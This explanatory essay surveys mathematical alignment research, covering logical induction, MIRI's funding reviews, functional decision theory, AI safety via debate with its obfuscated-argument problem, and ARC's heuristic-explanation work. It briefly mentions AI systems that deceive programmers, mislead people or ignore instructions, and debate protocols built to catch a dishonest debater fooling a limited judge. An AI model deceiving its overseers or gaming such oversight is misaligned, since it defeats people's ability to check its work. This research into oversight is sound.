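The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader makes almost nothing. Suppose there is just one sentence, with price p in dollars, and two traders. The first buys 0.1 − p shares and the second buys 2 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 0.9 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.3. At 30 cents the first trader sells a fifth of a share and the second buys a fifth of a share, so the reasoner has nothing at stake.

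With many sentences, the combined trader's order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It defines a rule that takes any list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys a sentence only if it already costs $1 and sells only if the price is zero, so it can't make a profit. A computer can't always find such prices exactly, but it can search until it finds some at which the profit on day n is at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars. Over all days these profits total at most $1, so no trader exploits the market.

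### What follows from the criterion

Most proofs of the other properties describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. Suppose a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Every price must therefore approach a limit. By similar arguments, these limits obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

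Logical inductors also learn patterns before the prover confirms them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Proving this for the nth input means running the program, which might take centuries. For large enough n, a logical inductor still assigns the nth case a probability near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

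The reasoner is calibrated only in a limited sense. If it gives a probability near 80 percent to infinitely many sentences on a list, and the proportion of those sentences that are true settles down, it settles at 80 percent. But the proportion need not settle. If a million sentences all depend on whether the same unpredictable digit is even, for example, 50 percent is the right probability for each, though they will be either all true or all false.

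A logical inductor also trusts itself. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it would give the sentence at least 95 percent now. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding kind of trust for a system that relies on proof, and MIRI had started from this obstacle in 2013.

A logical inductor's probability for an unprovable statement always settles below 1. In the case of the slow program, the inductor therefore ends up certain of each output but never certain of the unprovable general statement that all outputs are 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues show that any computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit has this limitation.

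*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the paper, lists twelve requirements for reasoning of this kind, many of them from earlier philosophers and logicians. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to meet only two, that the method be computable and that it be hard to exploit, and the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the definition is natural, though weaker than the evidence for Turing's definition of computability, which several people reached independently from different directions. The full paper also lists five requirements that the algorithm doesn't meet or may not meet.

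One of the five is efficiency. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, and the paper gives no running time for it. Even a much faster logical inductor would have no computable limit on how long the price of a given theorem takes to approach $1. Suppose we could calculate deadlines by which the price of any provable sentence must be within any chosen distance of $1. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. The search would eventually find a proof if one existed, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. This would decide provability, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible.

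Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out that theory, but its basic idea, to consult many predictors and reward the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would also lead to practical methods.

So far, the work building on logical induction has been theoretical. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agent tests hypotheses that predict rewards, and follows the ones that yield the rewards they predict. They presented the work at the conference on reasoning about knowledge where logical induction had appeared six years before. Demski had worked at MIRI, so this is only partly a case of outsiders taking up the theorem.

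### What the reviewers thought in 2016

Logical induction was still unpublished when Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made AI risk a priority, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI sent it five results from the previous eighteen months. Four concerned probabilities for unproved statements, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on programs that reason about similar programs. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed the papers.

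The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' discussion by saying the whole batch was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.

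The papers sent to reviewers were not a fair sample of MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano had helped to write. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy also left out the one paper MIRI had written for academic readers, on agents that learn about one another. No outside reviewer saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked for it to stay confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, assessed it.

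MIRI (2016) replied that the reviewers were wrong to think two of the papers unimportant, because both led directly to logical induction. It acknowledged that its exposition might be weak. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, nevertheless called the reviews a very valuable record of what experts thought.

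MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. The 2013 strategy, though, relied on outsiders quickly picking up a precisely stated problem, and the reviews are good evidence that this was hard. Most of these reviewers didn't see why the results mattered, even though they had relevant expertise and were asked to read the papers closely.

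Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, citing both MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and its own uncertainty about its verdict. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received.

### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the part of MIRI's research it called "highly reliable agent design", which included logical induction, decision theory and the trust problem. He had spent about 100 hours on the agenda for the 2016 review alone. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system could be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they couldn't explain what such a system was doing. He still gave the research only about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned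 AI, even if it reached maturity and nobody did much other alignment research. Allowing for other research, his estimate was about 10 percent.

Dewey mainly doubted whether the theory would ever apply to a real system. MIRI wanted something like a set of axioms for good reasoning, but Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete description of good reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of it to an agent that acts, were close precedents. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this was much less than MIRI hoped for. A practical system might also be unable to approximate the axioms without losing the properties that made them attractive.

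He also thought that a good theory would have won over more AI researchers. Dewey doubted that MIRI had failed to do so mainly because it worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and had praised the one they thought was good. MIRI's reputation had evidently not put academics off its ideas in general, since they had taken up other topics it had proposed, such as how to design an AI system that lets people correct it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had made the alignment problem a central theme of his work.

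The figure dropped from 20 to 10 percent because Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even a crude model of human values should be enough for such a system to recognize that people would not approve of being killed, and that it should ask when unsure. Dewey admitted that his arguments for this were loose. Training on human feedback did become standard, but it hasn't settled the question, since AI systems trained this way still sometimes mislead people or ignore their instructions.

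Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case fairly well, but that MIRI did not expect every small bug in an AI system to be fatal. MIRI worried about early design choices that look minor and are very hard to undo. His example was the decision by C's designers in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents.

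Dewey asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. Soares said that the problems on MIRI's list usually did not correspond in a simple way to particular AI failures. MIRI had many specific failures in mind, such as a system that deceives its programmers, and it expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with all of them. Basic science often works this way, and Dewey accepted that it has an excellent record. But this approach makes the programme very hard to judge from outside, because a theorem can be correct and elegant without anyone being able to say which problem in a real AI system it has made easier.

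Despite all this, Dewey wanted someone to fund the work. He thought that few others would, and that a 10 percent chance of significant help was worth paying for. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Open Philanthropy (2017) went further that October and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher, whom it described as generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years.

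Logical induction changed an important funder's mind, but through one enthusiastic reader, who came from machine learning. This does not show that mathematicians had started to care about the problem.

### Philosophers and decision theory

Dewey judged MIRI's decision theory differently. He was fairly sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. It had few advocates among professional philosophers, but here he attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He noticed the apparent inconsistency and explained that he had expert testimony in favour of the decision theory and nothing comparable for the rest.

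MIRI's version is called functional decision theory. Suppose you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. According to causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, you should defect, because your choice can't affect what the copy does. Under functional decision theory, you consider what would happen if your decision procedure gave each possible answer. The copy runs the same procedure, so it gives the same answer. You should therefore cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier you both get 2 points instead of 1.

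Philosophers have had mixed reactions to functional decision theory. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, and Soares defended it in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. But Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed another paper on the theory, explained in 2018 why he remained unconvinced. One of his examples is a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and doing so can only make his life worse.

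The theory also lacks a way to reason about logically impossible cases. A decision procedure that outputs "cooperate" could not have output "defect", any more than 7 could have been even. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would help, since a logical inductor must assign some probability to a false statement until the prover refutes it. They could not guarantee that these probabilities would be sensible, and they left the problem open.

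### MIRI changes direction

By the time these arguments appeared in print, MIRI was moving away from open mathematical research. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its newer work private by default, partly for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked there, described his technical job as mostly "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Whatever the policy's merits for safety, private work could not win academic standing, because other researchers can't use or admire theorems they aren't allowed to read. At the end of 2020 MIRI said this newer line of research had largely failed.

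In 2013 MIRI handed public outreach to other organisations so that it could concentrate on mathematics. It reversed these priorities in January 2024, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The agent foundations team left that June to work independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

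Its former researchers have scattered. Garrabrant left with the team in 2024. Demski still works on the trust problem and co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research, which studies, mostly by experiment, how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

Agent foundations now depends on small groups and on meetings that its own researchers organise. Iliad, an organisation for mathematical work on alignment, held conferences in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025, and Carnegie Mellon University hosted one on agent foundations in March 2025. Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft divided the reviewers in 2016, leads a programme that draws on machine learning theory. Much of the work still appears first on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers comment on one another's posts, and some is never published in a journal.

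## Alignment questions posed as complexity theory

MIRI asked outsiders to learn new definitions before they could see why its theorems mattered. Other alignment researchers started from complexity theory, which mathematicians already accepted. They wanted to know how a person can check the work of a much more capable AI system. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists had studied a similar situation in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

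### Debate before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue. Each gives an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination.

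The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his colleagues could not prove this about people, but they proved a result about a simplified game in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. In this game, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Without an opponent to criticise the AI system's answer, the same judge could decide only problems in NP.

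For example, suppose the judge wants to know how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6, but Alice says 7. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob challenges one of the halves. They then do the same with that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | Her claims for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
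| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice's two claims must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one claim is false too. After four rounds the only question left is whether 15 is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. For the primes up to 2<sup>100</sup>, the debate takes only 100 rounds, although there are about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers in that range.

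The same trick works for any problem in PSPACE. An algorithm with polynomial memory may run for an exponential number of steps, but Alice can state what its memory contains halfway through, and Bob can say which half of the run is wrong. After polynomially many rounds they disagree about a single step.

Complexity theorists learned little from this theorem. Its proof is two sentences long because it relies on a result in Sipser's textbook. Ashok Chandra and colleagues had already studied similar games in 1981. Irving and his colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only".

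Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE with only one untrustworthy prover. But his proof fails when the problem involves an oracle, and alignment researchers treat human judgement as an oracle because nobody has a formula for it. They therefore need protocols that relativise, meaning they still work when everyone can consult the same oracle. Debate relativises, although this property was a defect in work on P versus NP.

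### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob needs to know the true number of primes in each half. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps for numbers of n bits.

Beth Barnes described a worse difficulty in 2020, the "obfuscated arguments problem". Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one. If he guesses wrong, he challenges a true claim and loses. Arguments like this also arose unplanned in experiments.

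*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

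People don't all give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem assumes that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ.

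The number of human judgements is then proportional to K<sup>2</sup>. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. This is another case where big-O notation omits a constant that matters, although the version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants.

The main limitation is that Alice needs an argument that a person could in principle check by reading all of it. A long legal contract meets this condition. An advanced AI system might know something without being able to write out such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether another protocol could cover these cases.

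Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues gave a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They debate that part in the same way, and a human judges the last round. Alice gains if she has the direction right and loses if she has it wrong, in proportion to Bob's error.

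Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives Alice's overall claim no chance, but each of its ten parts a 90 percent chance. Suppose she picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten the range has no factor and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it has one and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing unless she knows where the factor is.

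Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using a limited amount of extra computation. That amount includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts Alice splits a claim into. For ten parts the factor is about a billion, so she can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten parts that all have to be true has ρ = 10. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, which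 is safer than accepting a false one.

Stability also affects how much an honest debater can expect to win. The theorem guarantees average winnings of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels of argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Such a small advantage may be hard for a training process to detect.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Other cryptographers had proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. But Chen and colleagues found one that works if the result would stay the same when a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. The prover commits to a full list of the answers and proves that its conclusion follows from them, and the judge checks a random sample.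 If the result can tolerate 1 percent wrong answers, the judge checks 200. When more than 1 percent are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99<sup>200</sup>, about 13 percent, and repeating the check lowers it. Chen and colleagues have not yet studied which real tasks are this robust.

Most experiments on debate test whether it helps a particular judge, and do not measure stability or how much computation an honest debater needs. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, also a program, that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Later experiments with language models as debaters and judges also gave some positive results, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The experiments that produced obfuscated arguments bear more directly on the theory, because they showed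 that its assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power mattered in practice.

### Estimating without proof

Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal calculations. Proving much about a network with billions of parameters is probably impossible, so ARC studies heuristic arguments, which give a reasonable estimate without a proof.

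Number theorists have long used such arguments. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we treat n and n + 2 as independent, we expect about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by two. But they aren't, since if n is odd then so is n + 2. Correcting for this, and for similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169.

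*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes the first step of this argument as a general principle, which is to assume that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A new argument can therefore change an estimate, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Logicians have exact rules for what counts as a proof. Nobody has such rules for heuristic arguments, and ARC wants to find some. Logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is about deducing estimates from the arguments given.

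Such estimates might reveal failures too rare for testing to find. If a network does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of showing it.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers, who had commented on MIRI's draft in 2013, later suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are Boolean circuits whose gates can all be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

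Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no π.

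Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. When n is 10, there are 2<sup>20</sup> inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in ten zeros with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e<sup>−1,024</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. In this case π can simply be a statement that the circuit flips every bit. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has an explanation of this kind that is short enough to check.

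An explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most theorists doubt that claim, and ARC presents its conjecture as a much weaker version of it.

The conjecture would be very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, it is true, provided that fewer than 1 percent of random circuits have property P. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks that condition very likely holds, and would give up the conjecture if it didn't. Under that condition, a refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of set theory either, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. So mathematicians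 may be unable to settle the question even though ARC has stated it exactly. ARC still hopes to find a particular V that probably works.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained neural network is also very unlikely to arise by chance. It predicts its training data far better than a random network does. If every surprising property of a circuit has an explanation, the network's accuracy should have one too. ARC could then use the explanation to notice when the network starts producing its answers for a different reason. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence in this approach and change direction.

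The conjecture covers only one property of reversible circuits, and even if true, it doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. But he gives less than even odds that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

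ARC has since moved to a more practical question, whether analysing a quantity's structure can always estimate it at least as well as random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling for one simple kind of neural network when it is wide and has random weights. It leaves open whether structural analysis can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks. Trained networks will probably be harder still, and analysing them may require knowing how the training went. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

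### Which theorists have joined

Complexity theorists have worked on debate in a way that mathematicians rarely did with MIRI's problems. The first version of the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because the paper defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. The corrected definition is closely related to block sensitivity, the subject of Nisan and Szegedy's conjecture.

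Szegedy has worked on debate too, co-writing *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) with Ilan Newman and others. The paper studies how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For any function that a circuit of s gates computes, log<sub>2</sub>s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its value and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

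This result could also help complexity theorists. If they showed that the judge needs at least log<sub>2</sub>n + 6 bits for some problem in NP with n input bits, they would prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared, the best known bound for such a problem was about 5n.

Some of this interest follows funding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a funding call in 2025 that included complexity theory among its priorities, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and £27 million in total funding. The grants covered many other subjects, including economics and cognitive science, so these totals don't show how many complexity theorists applied. The programme supported the work by Chen, Kalai and Xi.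 Grants of up to £1 million give theorists a reason to connect their work to alignment, much as the NSF once gave computer scientists a reason to add theory. The programme has since closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar one in 2026 as unlikely.

The 2023 debate paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, a sign of acceptance in machine learning more than in mathematics. The 2025 theorem about single provers appeared at the Theory of Cryptography Conference, but as work on cryptographic proofs.

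Irving left AISI in 2026 to help found Resolution, a non-profit that combines alignment theory with experiments and plans to raise $100–150 million at first. Its founders want to prove that methods such as debate are safe under certain assumptions about training, but they don't aim to prove this for neural networks themselves. They acknowledge that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build the most advanced AI systems.

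## The argument that agency can be formalised as computation was

Supporters of agent foundations often point to the history of computing. Turing worked out what computers could and couldn't do before anyone had built a modern one, so perhaps mathematicians can work out how powerful AI agents will behave before anyone builds them. Alex Altair, who studies the mathematics of AI agents at the research group Dovetail, makes this comparison directly in *Agent foundations* (2025).

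Altair thinks many people misunderstand his field because it is neither science nor mathematics. Scientists test theories against observations, and mathematicians prove theorems that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agency, which is real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He thinks this can work because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. In the essay he calls the field "kinda like" computer science.

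He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, even though Archimedes knew people who could calculate, because someone has to have seen enough of the world to think of "computing machines" as a concept. But he thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory without inventing the transistor if they had needed it to save the world, since they had enough data and lacked only the right concepts.

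For this history to show that agent foundations can do for alignment what theory did for computing, five things have to be true:

1. Agency has a natural definition that researchers can still find.
2. Researchers can build most of the theory without experiments.
3. The theorems will apply to the AI systems that companies actually build.
4. If mathematicians come to respect the formal work, they will respect the rest of alignment more too.
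5. There is enough time.

Altair doesn't argue that respect will spread in this way. That idea comes from MIRI's strategy of 2013.

### Whether agency has a natural definition

Altair is "pretty sure" that there are natural concepts to find, such as a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it. The best evidence that computation was a natural concept was that Turing, Church and others started from very different definitions and ended up with the same class of functions. Nothing like this has happened with agency. Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

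Two proposed definitions of an agent show the difficulty. In decision theory, an ideal agent maximises expected utility, meaning it scores every possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and takes the action with the highest total. Jon Garcia, a reader of the essay, suggested instead that an agent keeps its own internal state within the limits it needs to survive, and can represent and pursue arbitrary goals. A chess program that always picks the move most likely to win fits the first definition but not the second, because it does nothing to keep itself running. So nobody can prove these two definitions equivalent, whereas mathematicians did prove that Church's and Turing's definitions of computability were equivalent.

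The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous outsider, who suggested that computation may be "sort of a one-off" in how well it formalises. People have many intuitive ideas that nobody has managed to make exact, and the comparison with computation assumes that agency will not be one of them.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar doubt in September 2018, when he named the view he was criticising "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* quotes him describing it as the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on evolutionary fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for how fit a particular animal is, because that depends on its whole body and surroundings. Ngo thought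 intelligence was probably more like fitness.

One of his readers defended the realists with an analogy to astronomy. The first people who expected planets to follow a simple rule wrongly chose circles, but their successors found the right rule, while people who expected no rule had nothing to work on. Ngo replied that if sociologists studying happiness or investors trying to predict which start-ups will succeed made the same argument, they might waste a great deal of time looking for an elegant equation.

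Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that the case for MIRI's work didn't depend much on the difference. Biologists have useful mathematics about natural selection, although they can't calculate an animal's fitness from first principles. This is a good answer to Ngo, but it gives up much of the analogy with computing. If evolutionary theory is the right precedent, then so is the way biologists developed it, which involved a huge amount of observation.

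Ngo later wrote, in a comment on Altair's essay, that he now held something very close to the realism he had criticised, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't explain there what had persuaded him.

Meanwhile, some people inside the field have become more doubtful. *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) compares agency with biological life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many different mechanisms. Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One critic replied that any good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are removed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this describes what such a theory would look like without showing that one exists.

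The best evidence for the argument is probably still logical induction, whose definition turned out to meet ten requirements it wasn't designed for. But the definition covers only good beliefs, and an agent also needs goals and a way of choosing actions.

### What Turing was doing in 1936

Altair writes that Turing "was not doing pure math for math's sake" and wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. He adds that Turing "obviously had considerable experience with computers". Neither claim fits the 1936 paper well. It answered Hilbert's decision problem, the "computers" in it were people, and the first electronic computer to store its own program did not run until 1948.

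Two readers, gjm and dsj, pointed this out. dsj remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed his theory to solve Hilbert's problem, and that the theory only happened to suit the people who later built computers. Altair answered that he was "not very confident" of his version and was happy that they had flagged the point.

The correction helps Altair in one respect, because Turing found the right concept without doing experiments or planning to build anything. That is a more striking success for pure thought than the one in the essay.

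In another respect, Turing's case weakens the argument, because Hilbert's question gave Turing a way to tell whether his definition was good enough. The definition had to cover every procedure a person could follow, and be exact enough for him to prove that none of them could do what Hilbert asked. Logicians also already wanted the answer. Agent foundations has no problem like this. MIRI had to pose its own problems, such as how one AI system can trust its successor, and most of the outside reviewers in 2016 didn't see why the answers mattered.

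### Doing without experiments

Altair writes that being asked what experiments he plans feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and creating them as an experiment would be too dangerous. He thinks current AI models don't show the behaviour he is interested in. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday experience fits many theories of matter, but he believes he has learned enough about agents from decades of living among people and long discussions with other researchers.

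The anonymous critic objected that experiments are how people distinguish theories that describe the world from the far more numerous theories that are just as elegant but don't. Enthusiasts forget this because the pure mathematics that later proved useful is far better known than the rest. The critic also thought Altair had more to experiment on than he admitted. People and language models are both somewhat agentic, and anyone can test language models cheaply and as often as they like. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there seems to be little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI system.

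Another reader, aysja, replied with a list of fundamental ideas that came from thinking rather than from experiments. The list included information theory, Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an irregular kind of crystal. Aysja pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and argued that a low success rate doesn't rule out an approach whose successes have contributed so much.

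The critic replied that scientists kept and corrected these ideas because they later tested them. This is true of the ideas from physics and biology, but much less true of Turing machines, which mathematicians accepted because of arguments and proofs. So aysja's list shows that thinking is a good way to find concepts. Whether researchers can then do without experiments depends on whether agency is more like computation or genes.

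Altair's other precedents don't help him much. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, as he notes, but they can observe it with telescopes. He says nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try, but by then they had spent years measuring how atoms split, and Enrico Fermi's team had built a series of smaller test piles before the first working reactor. Quantum computing is a better example, since theorists worked out much of it before there were machines. However, they were relying on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades.

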